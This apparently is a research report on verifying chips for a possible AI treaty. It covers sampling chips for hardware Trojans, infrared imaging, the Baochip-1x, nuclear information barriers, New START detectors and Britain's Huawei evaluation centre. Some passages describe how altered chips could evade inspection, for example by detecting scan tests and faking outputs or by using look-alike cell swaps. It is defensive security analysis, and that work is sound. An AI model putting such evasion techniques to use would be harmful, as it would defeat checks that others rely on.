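| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | about 300 | 3.2 years |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | about 3,000 | 32 years |

Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating. A prover who wants to finish training in a few months needs so many doctored chips that a random sample of 29 would probably include one. A much lower limit on training would require a larger sample, because a prover could exceed it with fewer doctored chips.

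Sampling is much less useful to the prover, who fears that the chips will be used to spy on it. One doctored chip in the right machine might be enough to leak a model's weights. If there is only one among 100,000, opening 300 gives a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. The prover would have to rely more on blocking the chip's communications, or on a method that can check every chip.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a doctored chip when they open one. If they recognise only half of them, p effectively falls to 0.5 per cent, and 300 inspections give a 78 per cent chance of detecting at least one. If the change consists of look-alike cells, the chance may be close to zero however many chips they open.

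Photographing chips also takes a long time. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to photograph about one square millimetre at 28 nanometres. At that rate, one microscope would need 450 days to photograph one square millimetre of each of 300 chips. If the chips measured 4 millimetres on each side, photographing them whole would take about 20 years with one microscope, or one year with 20. Two governments could do this, but they would probably choose to photograph the most important blocks on most of the sample and the whole chip on only a few.

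The verifier has to choose the sample at random, ideally after the chips have reached the data centre. If the prover knew in advance which chips the inspectors would open, it could make sure that those matched the published design. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, looks for a sampling scheme that many parties could share, so that buyers would not have to rely on the manufacturer's honesty alone.

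### Looking through the back of the chip

Bunnie Huang, the designer of the Baochip-1x, has been developing a method of inspecting a chip that leaves it intact. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres or more. In some modern packages, the bare back of the silicon faces upwards when the chip is on its circuit board, so an infrared lamp can shine through the silicon and a modified digital camera can record the reflections from the lowest layer of metal.

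Huang calls this IRIS, for "infra-red, in situ". His automated machine photographs a whole chip in minutes, and he has published its design files and software so others can build one. At five minutes per chip, ten such machines could photograph 100,000 chips in about five weeks, so the two states could check every verification chip, including the ones they plan to use.

X-rays can also produce a detailed image of a chip without destroying it, but the best technique needs a particle accelerator the size of a building. Huang reports that this technique takes about three hours to scan 20 cubic microns, which is far smaller than a grain of sand.

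Infrared pictures are much coarser. A conventional microscope cannot separate details much smaller than half the wavelength of the light, which here means about 500 nanometres. What this allows depends on the manufacturing process:

| | 130 nm chip | 22 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Memory blocks, processor cores and connection pads | can be counted | can be counted |
| Individual gates | probably countable | only a few pixels each |
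| Undetected extra logic | little | up to a couple of dozen flip-flops |
| Wires between gates | mostly invisible | invisible |

The surface of the chip's back also affects how clear the image is. The 22-nanometre chip these estimates are based on had fine ridges there, which blurred the image. Polishing is fairly common in the industry, but a chipmaker does it only if the customer asks. In 2024 Huang was also still working on software to recognise and count the gates automatically.

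Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) applies infrared imaging to the problem of hidden memory. A dishonest designer could add several kilobytes of memory that stayed switched off until it received a secret sequence of numbers. Neither ordinary software nor measurements of the chip's size or power use would reveal it. But even the smallest memory block is easy to see in an infrared image, so inspectors could count the blocks and compare the total with the published source code.

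They can also count the columns in each block, but not the rows. In one of the Baochip-1x's memories, an extra row would hold 128 bits, enough for a copy of an encryption key. Huang thinks that someone with special access to the factory might be able to add one, and calls detection by infrared "a coin toss". The attacker would still have to hide the circuits that used the row. Infrared inspection reduces the space for hidden memory from kilobytes to perhaps a few dozen bytes.

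Infrared imaging would not catch the Ibex backdoor by itself, because the backdoor adds no gates and at 22 nanometres a swapped cell appears as just a few grey pixels. Huang proposes combining infrared with scan chains to catch such changes. Scan chains are test circuits, already present in most chips, that link the registers into long strings. A tester loads a pattern of bits, lets the gates process it and reads out the result, which shows whether the logic between the registers is correct.

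A maliciously altered chip could detect the test and produce correct outputs only during the test. This would require extra gates, and infrared imaging limits how many could go unnoticed. The tester can make the deception harder by dividing the registers into several chains and feeding them unpredictable patterns at high speed. The test would then probably expose a change that added no gates, and the images should reveal one that added enough gates to fake the outputs.

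This argument is good but has not yet been proven. Huang says the method is probabilistic and would like a mathematical proof of how much logic a given test could miss. Manufacturers would also have to reveal their test patterns, which they normally keep secret, and leave the scan chains working until the inspectors had finished. The chains would then have to be permanently disabled, because a thief could use them to read the chip's secrets.

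### The Baochip-1x

The Baochip-1x is the first chip Huang designed for this kind of inspection. TSMC makes it with a 22-nanometre process. It has a 350-megahertz RISC-V processor, four smaller processors for input and output, 2 megabytes of working memory and 4 megabytes of permanent storage. Like Earl Grey, it has encryption circuits, a random number generator and sensors that detect tampering. Vedhathiri reports in *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip* that the electronic badge for DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, was built around the chip.

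Huang could afford it only because another company paid for most of the chip. Crossbar, which develops memory technology, was designing a security chip and wanted advice on open source. In return for his help, Crossbar let him put processors of his choice in some unused space and sell his own version. Both versions are made from the same masks, but each has a different processor switched on.

As a result, the silicon also contains Crossbar's Arm processor, whose design is proprietary. Huang's customers do not use it, but a treaty inspector would want to know what keeps it switched off and whether anyone could turn it back on. A chip made for a treaty should leave out the Arm processor.

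The clock generator is also closed, as are the bus and the other parts that Huang regards as "wires". Infrared inspection can confirm that these blocks are in the right places and about the right size, but it cannot show what is inside them, and no source code has been published to compare them with. The bus seems the most worrying for a treaty because secrets pass through it, so an open replacement would be a sensible early investment.

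Huang designed the chip for people who want to control their own keys and do not trust any vendor. Under a treaty, however, the prover has the chip in its own building and may attack it. The bare silicon that lets in an inspector's infrared light would presumably let in an attacker's laser as well. The states could inspect each chip and then seal it in a tamper-evident enclosure, but they would have to break the seal to inspect it again.

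Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to keep their designs closed. Banks and governments usually require a certificate, and Huang says that open security chips tend to score worse under Common Criteria because evaluators give credit for anything that makes a flaw harder to find, including secrecy. Governments negotiating a treaty could create demand for an inspectable chip by ordering one themselves.

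### Several checks and a neutral inspector

The experiments above support the conclusion of Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from Oxford, that no single technique is enough. Each method is blind to some changes that another could reveal:

| Change to the chip | Electron microscope, from the back | Infrared at 22 nm | Electrical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
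| Extra block of memory | visible | visible | may miss it if a secret code unlocks it |
| A few extra gates | visible (16 of 16 found) | may be too small | may miss them if they wait for a trigger |
| Ordinary cell swap | usually visible | not visible | likely to detect it if it is always active |
| Look-alike cell swap | may be invisible | not visible | the same |
| Changed doping | needs special imaging | not visible | the same |
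| Rerouted wires | may be hidden | not visible | the same |

Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Verification chips would clearly belong in that top tier, and Dorschel and colleagues' ranking of defences seems sensible for them. Strict control of the design files comes first, followed by avoiding look-alike cells and running electrical tests, all of which are cheap. Electron microscopy and special imaging of doping come last because they are expensive.

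Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing factory data without exposing trade secrets. Two rival states could do some of the work without a neutral body, because each could test its own random sample of chips in its own laboratory and would not have to trust the other's results. A neutral inspector would be most useful where the evidence is secret. TSMC would be very unlikely to give its cell library to a Chinese government laboratory, but it might let an international team work on its premises, compare the layout with the silicon, and report only the result.

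Both states would then have to trust the team, its microscopes and its software. Dorschel and colleagues have published their software, so each state could at least check that part. The team could also include specialists from both countries, with a rule that a chip passes only if both groups approve it.

Cloud companies have a similar problem with the chips they buy. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) records a meeting at which speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but "can't do it alone". A speaker from IBM there described a non-destructive method that uses data collected during manufacturing. Such data would be useful to a treaty inspector only if the factory could not falsify them.

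### What happens at the smallest sizes

Leading AI accelerators use manufacturing processes that their makers call 5, 4 or 3 nanometres, which are far more advanced than the 28-nanometre process at which Puschner and colleagues began to miss changes. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike as they shrink. They still expect their method to work on more advanced chips as long as the vias remain distinct, but they have not tested it on any.

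The size of the chips is as much of an obstacle as the size of the gates. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved at 28 nanometres, photographing an 800-square-millimetre accelerator with one microscope would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. Smaller gates need sharper pictures, and halving the width of each pixel would raise that to almost 14 years. Faster microscopes would help, but inspectors would also need the accelerator's layout, which is one of its maker's most valuable secrets. Infrared inspection would be of little use for finding Trojans. Huang expects that at the most advanced sizes it could reliably detect only those of hundreds of gates or more, and even that would require extra scan chains and other special design features.

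Designing a chip's layout to make Trojans hard to insert offers only partial protection. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest based on a 7-nanometre process, in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to secure their layouts against three attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

It would therefore be unwise to make an agreement depend on proving that a whole accelerator is free of Trojans. The parties could put the verification functions on a separate chip, made with a 28-nanometre or older process, and concentrate their inspections on that chip. Nuclear inspectors have chosen much older processors, from the 1970s.

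Chips made on an older process may still be fast enough. Huang notes that 22- and 28-nanometre chips can run at about a gigahertz. A circuit that encrypts 128 bits on every tick of a one-gigahertz clock handles 128 gigabits a second, so seven such circuits could keep up with the 800 gigabits a second that Petrie and Aarne want for a network card. The high-speed connections on either side might be harder to build, and manufacturers usually keep the designs of such analogue circuits closed.

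A separate chip is also easier to disconnect than one built into the accelerator, as the flexHEG designs showed. It still seems the better choice for a first agreement, because seals and cameras can guard the connection, while no available method can show that a 3-nanometre accelerator contains no extra circuitry.

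## Trusted processors for nuclear inspections

The closest precedent for a verification chip is an electronic instrument that measures a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it is genuine. Nuclear states have worked on such instruments since the late 1980s, and American, Russian, British and Norwegian engineers have all designed versions. No treaty has used one, and those built with the 1970s processors that some researchers favour have not passed the prototype stage.

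### The information barrier

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have limited missiles and bombers, but none has required inspectors to confirm that a warhead was real. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), this is because missiles and bombers were a good enough measure of nuclear strength, and because it was hard to check a warhead directly without revealing its design. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need such a check, because a state could hand over a fake and keep the real weapon.

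Inspectors could detect a fake warhead from its radiation. The spectrum of a warhead's gamma rays (the number of rays at each energy) depends on the weapon's materials, mass and shape, so it would also help a rival work out the design.

An information barrier is equipment that takes the full measurement, analyses it inside a closed system and displays only pass or fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two methods. The equipment can check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, a reference measurement of a warhead that inspectors have picked at random from a deployed missile. Comparing with a template takes minutes rather than hours, but the equipment has to store the template, which is secret.

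Like an AI verification chip, the information barrier has to satisfy both sides by protecting the host's secrets and preventing the host from passing off a fake. Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* describes a visit by Russian inspectors to the United States in the early 2000s, when the Americans showed them a green light as proof that some weapon components were real. One of the Russians replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

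### Sandia's processor and the Russian version

Around 2000, Sandia built two warhead-checking instruments, TRIS and TRADS. TRIS compares templates and TRADS measures attributes, but both use the same "trusted processor" to analyse the secret data. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) explains that this processor physically separates the analysis of the spectrum from the electronics that communicate with the user. Sharing one processor saved design work and let inspectors reuse their checking procedures. However, TRIS ran on an ordinary commercial processor with a version of DOS, so inspectors had to trust a lot of hardware and software that neither side had designed.

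VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, evaluated Sandia's processor and then began to develop its own. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues described the design in a 2007 paper, *Trusted Processor*, written with Keith Tolk of Sandia, who had also worked on TRADS. They set four requirements: the device must disclose no secrets, its result must be impossible to falsify, both parties must be able to understand it completely, and it must match an agreed reference device.

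A metal case blocks stray electronic signals that could reveal the host's secrets. Opening the case during a measurement erases the memory and cuts power to the instruments. The time the analysis takes could reveal something about what a warhead is made of, so the answer always appears after a fixed interval. An AI verification chip should also release its reports after a fixed interval. VNIITF considered masking stray signals with radio noise too, but rejected the idea because an extra transmitter would arouse suspicion.

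Inspectors mainly fear a hidden switch, which needs a mechanism that changes the result and a way to activate it during real measurements but not during tests. Kryukov and colleagues think inspectors can rule out such a mechanism in the software. The device has no operating system, and its small program is written in assembly language, in which each line corresponds to one processor instruction. Its circuit boards have only two layers, so all the wiring is visible.

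They are much less confident about the chips. No available document shows the actual structures in the silicon, and even if one did, inspectors could not quickly check it. In the worst case, every chip might contain parts of a "shadow processor" that could alter the result. Buying chips on the open market from several makers would help but guarantee nothing. VNIITF therefore tries to block the signal that would activate such a processor, using the shielded case and sensors that reset the device if they detect a suspicious signal.

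However, the case can't block the signal from the radiation detector. A host that had planted a switch might be able to activate it with an unusual pattern of radiation from the fake warhead. The problem would be worse for an AI verification chip, because the prover chooses the data that pass through it, up to 800 gigabits a second in Petrie and Aarne's network card.

Inspectors could test the Russian device in two modes. In open mode, they connect a computer, measure radioactive sources whose properties they know and look at the intermediate results. In closed mode, which is used for real warheads, the computer is disconnected. Switching between modes resets the hardware, so nobody can secretly return to open mode with warhead data in memory. Similarly, inspectors could watch an AI verification chip measure a harmless training run before it is connected to anything secret.

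### Electronics older than their purpose

*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt and Göttsche, 2016) proposed building information barriers from a common, heavily tested kit rather than unique hardware. The prototype used the Red Pitaya, a small computer board that combines a fast digitiser with an FPGA. The paper called the board an open-hardware platform, but only the software and FPGA modules were open. The board's processor and circuit were proprietary, as Kütt and Glaser later acknowledged. The prototype also ran Linux, which is far too large for inspectors to check line by line.

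Kütt and Glaser then went to the other extreme. Their second prototype, IBX II, is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with a 6502 processor, a chip from the 1970s. They added one card to power a standard gamma-ray detector and another to digitise its signals. All their designs are open source and cost about $250, according to Princeton Engineering. The device works as follows:

1. It records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 256 channels. At a typical rate of 2,000 a second, this takes a little over two minutes.
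2. It finds a peak of known energy from some slightly radioactive welding rods around the detector, and uses this to correct the energy scale.
3. It merges the channels into 12 broad bins.
4. It compares the count in each bin, M, with the template's count, T, and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

If the template has 400 counts in a bin and the object gives 440, that bin adds 40²/400 = 4 to the total. Kütt and Glaser chose a pass mark of 100 for their tests, but two states would have to negotiate one. They measured a cobalt source 150 times as the genuine item, then added a weak caesium source to represent a fake and took another 150 measurements. The totals for the two were clearly separate. The test used laboratory sources, not warheads, but it showed that a one-megahertz processor can do the calculation with a program of about 4,000 bytes.

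Two arguments favor using a processor as old as the 6502. First, it has only 4,237 transistors, which leaves little room for a hidden function, and hobbyists have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. Second, it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw that could defeat a warhead inspection whose equipment nobody had yet designed.

Both arguments apply only to a genuine 6502. A company still makes the chip, so a new one could come from a factory under one side's influence. A cheat could also put a modern imitation in an old package. The 6502 measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres, an area that could hold about 25 million logic cells at the density of the 28-nanometre chip that Puschner and colleagues photographed. The imitation would look nothing like the original under a microscope, so inspectors could catch it by opening a few chips. Kütt and Glaser had not yet done such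 a comparison in 2019, but they planned to use X-rays or to confirm the age of the parts.

The digitising card also contains a commercial converter chip, and the power supply is a ready-made module. Kütt and Glaser say they could easily replace the module with separate parts.

The argument that an old chip can be trusted because it predates any motive to tamper with it works poorly for AI verification. Earl Grey's designers froze its RTL in 2023, before any treaty had specified a verification chip. But Earl Grey is a security chip, so a general backdoor that leaked keys would have been valuable from the start, whereas nobody had much reason to put one in a processor for home computers and arcade games.

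### Dividing the device between the two sides

Sandia has instead looked for ways to use modern processors without trusting them completely. Polack and colleagues report several lessons from earlier exercises, including two around 2000 in which Russians took part. It is hard to establish trust in equipment that has a microprocessor and a lot of built-in software, especially if some of the code is proprietary. Treaty talks also move too quickly for engineers to develop an instrument from scratch, so designs must be easy to adapt. Commercial detectors have become less suitable because many now include wireless links.

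The proposed system is a chain of six kinds of module, from the power supply and detector to the display. Each does one simple job that inspectors can test separately, and data flow in only one direction. The processor near the end of the chain receives only a short table of counts and can't send a command back to the detector. The two states could also supply alternating modules, so that each controls the inputs and outputs of the other's modules.

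Brotz, Polack and colleagues chose an FPGA over a microprocessor because it has fewer unneeded functions (*Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, 2023). VNIITF had similarly judged programmable logic the most transparent option in 2007, though slow to develop. Because engineers can reprogram the FPGA for different sensors, inspectors would need to learn only one set of checks.

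A year later, the team described an information barrier in which the host supplies the hardware that processes secret data and the inspector supplies its firmware (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*). Each side also brings its own electronics for communicating with the device. The host knows that its hardware has no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows what the firmware calculates.

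The most useful idea for AI verification in the nuclear work is probably to have the prover build the chip and the verifier write the program that checks the rules. The prover could limit the chip's output to a short report at fixed times. It should hand over the hardware for joint storage before it sees the program, because otherwise it could design a switch into the hardware to defeat that program. The prover would still want to read the program before it ran.

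### Leaving out the digital chip

Kowitt and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have built an information barrier with no digital chip or software in the measurement path. A machine fires pulses of neutrons at the object. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. Each type of uranium absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in time windows agreed in advance and displays the total on a row of lights.

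The circuit consists of about 500 parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each roughly a centimetre in size. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. Inspectors can X-ray any part, test it on a bench or break it open. The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so that even the counts don't reveal the warhead's properties. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium plates from depleted uranium plates, which stood in for a fake.

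The researchers contrast this with digital chips, where they say current methods cannot rule out hidden logic among millions of transistors. That is a little too pessimistic about added gates, given how many Puschner and colleagues detected at 28 nanometres, but fair for subtler changes. They also concede that someone could swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and have not yet worked out how to check the detector, cables and power supply.

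Other groups have tried similar approaches. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* uses an analogue barrier in a test for explosives. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrates parts of a method that compares an object with a reference warhead without revealing the design of either. Philippe and d'Errico made a passive sensor that does not depend on trusted electronics (*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, 2020). These methods work because radiation passes through physical objects. An AI training run has no comparable signal that reveals what the model is learning, so a verifier will probably need some digital electronics.

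| Audit question | VNIITF's processor | 6502 prototype | Analogue circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Full documents for both parties, but not for the silicon inside the chips. | Public software and card designs. Hobbyists have reconstructed the processor. | Public circuit design. |
| Correctness | Small program that inspectors can test with known sources. | Separated the real item from the fake in 300 measurements. | Told enriched from depleted uranium. Has no software. |
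| Fabrication match | Not shown for the chips. | Feasible, but not yet done in 2019. | Feasible part by part, but without an agreed procedure. |
| Physical protection | Shielded case that erases secrets when someone opens it. | None in the prototype. | Left to future work. |
| Binding | Depends on the detector and its cables. | A constant calibration source shows that the detector works. | Detector and cables not yet covered. |

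### CATALINK, an open hotline

Open hardware has also been proposed for communication between nuclear states. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes CATALINK, a proposed emergency hotline for their leaders. In *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted* (2020), Minnich, a software engineer at Google, argued that CATALINK's users would have to trust the system down to the transistors, and that all of it must therefore be open source. Minnich recommended RISC-V processors and new software in safer languages such as Rust.

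He admitted that this would be expensive. A RISC-V board cost $1,000 at the time, while a conventional board with nearly ten times the computing power cost $30, so the open option gave about 1/300 of the performance for the money. That hardly matters for a device that sends short text messages. A more serious problem is that a RISC-V chip can still be closed. Minnich's example was a closed SiFive chip that ran Keystone.

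CATALINK is a planned hotline between governments that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which runs the project, still calls a blueprint. It would combine a simple messaging device called the Puck, a worldwide radio network and an interface between them. According to IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), the institute announced in May 2025 that it had Swiss and German support through 2027, and it held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026. An article from the European Leadership Network describes the project as ready for evaluation by the nuclear-armed states, but none of them appears to have adopted it.

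A hotline should also be an easier case than a verification chip. Each government could build its own device from the shared design and keep it on its own territory, and neither device would measure the other side's secrets. If nuclear states won't adopt open hardware even for a hotline, better technology alone will probably not persuade them to accept it in their data centres.

### What New START inspectors actually used

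New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011 and expired in February 2026. Its inspectors used a neutron detector that Sandia had developed for a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Polack and colleagues call it the only radiation detector ever used in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Inspectors used it to confirm that an object on a missile or bomber was not a warhead. The neutron count from a harmless object is not secret, so the detector needed no information barrier.

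The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* specifies how the two sides would check the equipment. If the inspecting side supplied it, the procedure was:

1. The inspecting side provided one example of each model, and the host had 30 days to study it and accept or refuse it.
2. The inspecting side brought between one and three sets to each place where its teams entered the country. The host had eight hours to examine them and could partly take them apart, as long as it caused no damage.
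3. The sets stayed there in tamper-proof containers, inside a secure room.
4. At each inspection, the visiting team examined the containers, chose one set and tested it with a radioactive source.
5. At the missile or bomber base, the host's escort operated the detector while the inspectors watched.

The sides could also agree to use the host's detectors, which the inspectors then had the right to examine and partly take apart.

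Even the calculation was simple enough to do by hand. The escort first measured the background radiation twice, at least 50 metres from the weapon. If the average count was B, the normal threshold was

B + 4√B, rounded up to a whole number

For a background count B of 110, the threshold B + 4√B is 110 + 4 × 10.49 = 151.96, or 152. If the object's average count was 152 or less, the inspectors recorded it as non-nuclear. Random counts usually vary by about √B, so a harmless object would rarely exceed the threshold by chance. An electronic counter could do the arithmetic, but the host could ask for a check by hand.

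The treaty barred inspectors from bringing most other electronics. They brought tape measures, torches and pocket calculators, while the host supplied the camera and the satellite receivers used to confirm a missile silo's position. Inspectors could test the receivers at two places with known coordinates, one chosen by each side, and then keep them sealed until arriving at the silo. Either side could check a device it doubted by comparing the reading with something it already knew.

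These checks were much weaker against deliberate tampering. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors mostly confirmed that the detectors responded to a source, and did little or nothing to examine the counter's software. The paper proposes running a secret, random series of settings before the host receives the equipment, and running the same series again afterwards. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, someone may have altered the device. The method caught both kinds of tampering tested, but a switch that waited for a special signal might still escape detection.

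Russia accepted new American electronics when the old detectors wore out. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that Russian specialists examined the replacement for 30 days before it was approved. Sandia made fewer than 24 sets. By the time it replaced the old detectors, its staff had been phoning retired suppliers for spare parts. A long treaty based on one AI chip would also face the problem of finding parts for aging hardware.

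### Technical failure or lack of a treaty

Glaser concluded in *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018) that after almost thirty years of research, "no viable and widely accepted system has emerged". According to Kütt and Glaser, a system succeeds only if the host allows measurements of classified objects and the inspector has high confidence in the answer. They judged that no system had ever met both conditions. Later designs are simpler and divide control more cleverly, but there is no sign that two rival nuclear states have jointly accepted any of them for use on warheads. Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in 2024.

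The failure is partly technical. The remark about the green LED came from a real visit, and inspectors could do little to rule out a hidden switch in the microprocessor-based systems of that period.

But no treaty required governments to confirm warheads, so they never had to accept one of these systems. Engineers were designing for rules that nobody had negotiated, and negotiators had no proven instrument to write into a treaty. This makes the long record weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved.

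New START ended for political reasons. Both sides stopped inspections during the pandemic, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to NTI. The inspections could end without either side rejecting the detectors. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on new limits were under way when the treaty expired, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

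### How far the precedent applies to AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. Baker bases this optimism on the wider nuclear record, in which the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures and all grew out of weaker ones.

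However, those inspectors succeeded mostly by counting missiles, tracking nuclear material and detecting explosions from a distance. Baker calls for preparation that includes developing secure ways to check AI hardware without exposing secrets, which nuclear specialists have not achieved with warheads. This is one argument for designs that need no mutually trusted chip. Baker's advice to start with a limited system still seems right, because New START's detector gained acceptance by performing a very simple check.

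AI verification is also harder in several ways. IBX II can record up to 20,000 gamma rays a second at eight bits each, or 160,000 bits a second, while an 800-gigabit network card can carry five million times as much. The fullest version of Caliptra has almost 400 times as many logic gates as the 6502 has transistors. A warhead measurement lasts minutes with both sides present, but an AI verification chip would run for years in the prover's building.

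Continuous reporting also weakens the protection that a one-bit answer provides. If 100,000 chips each sent one bit an hour, they could leak about 110 megabytes a year. That is far too little for the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which take up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, but enough for a great deal of source code.

Sandia had fewer than 24 detector sets, so it could not have let inspectors destroy many of them. Destructive inspection would be more practical for verification chips, because two states that ordered 100,000 identical chips could easily spare 300 to be examined under a microscope.

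## Government inspection of foreign technology: Huawei, Nvidia's H20 and RISC-V

Governments have had to decide whether to trust foreign electronics even without a treaty. Britain spent years inspecting Chinese telecoms equipment, and in 2025 China demanded that Nvidia explain alleged backdoors in an AI chip. Both governments were in roughly the position of a prover, with another country's hardware on their own territory. The two cases therefore show what it takes to convince a state that a device won't spy on it or sabotage it, but they show much less about whether a device would report truthfully to a rival.

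### The Huawei centre in Banbury

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, near Oxford, under an agreement with the British government. The centre examined Huawei products for British phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned it, but the intelligence agency GCHQ, and later GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), decided which products it examined. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

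A parliamentary committee thought the staff should work for GCHQ rather than Huawei. A UK Government review decided to leave them inside Huawei, mainly so that they would have full access to equipment, code and design teams. An oversight board began work in 2014 to protect their independence. By 2018 the head of the NCSC chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young also checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

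Inspectors could read Huawei's source code and build copies of the operators' networks to test. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations with a staff of 38, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. Some were elementary, such as default passwords and memory errors in software that anyone on the public network could reach.

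The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Although Huawei had a seat, the board agreed the report unanimously. That is encouraging for a treaty because it suggests a joint body can agree on unwelcome technical facts.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from Chinese state interference. However, it warned that a range of attackers could exploit them. An intelligence service that knows of an accidental flaw has little need to plant one, and a deliberate flaw is harder to find in bad code. A verification chip would need to have far fewer defects than Huawei's products before inspectors could draw any conclusion from finding no backdoor.

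### Was it the same software?

The inspectors read source code, but the equipment ran binaries, the machine code that a compiler produces from source code. To check that the two matched, the centre tried to compile the source in Banbury and show that the result was equivalent to the version Huawei had released in China. The board calls this binary equivalence.

By the end of 2018 Huawei had supplied four products for this test. One, a piece of broadband equipment, had a repeatable build, but British operators could not install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. The centre had not finished checking the other three.

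The board traced the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. Some of its tools gave different results between runs, and others were so old that their makers no longer supported them. The build virtual machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and inspectors could not easily recreate many of these environments. Until Huawei fixed this, nobody could be confident that the inspected code was the code running in Britain.

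Huawei did make progress in 2020, when it provided eight product builds that inspectors could link to their source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. It also promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The problem was therefore solvable, but getting that far took ten years from the centre's opening.

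Software can match its inspected source code and still be of poor quality. The 2021 report praised the progress on binary equivalence but found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during the year.

A verification chip's firmware build should be made repeatable before anyone signs the treaty. Open firmware makes this easier to enforce, because any government can compile the published source and object if the result differs from the chip's firmware. Publication alone would not have helped Huawei's customers, since outsiders using the same source and the same unreliable tools would also have failed to reproduce the firmware. Silicon has no equivalent of recompiling, so inspectors would have to use the microscopes and electrical tests that Dorschel and colleagues recommend.

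### Can a confidential audit replace publication?

The Huawei centre is the best evidence that a government can usefully inspect foreign technology without its design being published. Huawei showed its most valuable code to a foreign government's inspectors without publishing it, and they found real flaws. By 2019 the NCSC thought it understood the installed equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency. No chipmaker is likely to publish the design of a leading AI accelerator, so a similar arrangement may be the only way to examine one.

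But the inspectors depended on Huawei and other governments in ways that readers of a public design do not. In 2020, the hardware arrived late for six of their nine requests. A contractual matter also limited which products the NCSC could choose that year. Staff could do their core work only inside the secure building, so pandemic lockdowns slowed them.

American sanctions were a much bigger problem. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. In May 2020 it extended the restrictions to many items made anywhere with American technology or software. The NCSC concluded that the new rule could stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to Banbury, because the centre legally belonged to Huawei. That November, Huawei moved the centre to a separate company that was not on the Entity List.

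Moving the centre did not help with Huawei's future products. Huawei would have to redesign them around other companies' processors or build new processors with new, untested tools. The NCSC thought it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in this equipment.

In July 2020 the British government set a timetable for removing Huawei from the country's 5G network by 2027 (Computer Weekly, *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*). *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the new technical advice to doubt that Huawei could still function as a supplier, rather than to a changed view of China's intentions. In October 2024 the minister Bryant told Parliament that two removal deadlines remained, the end of 2025 and the end of 2027 (Bryant 2024, *Huawei*).

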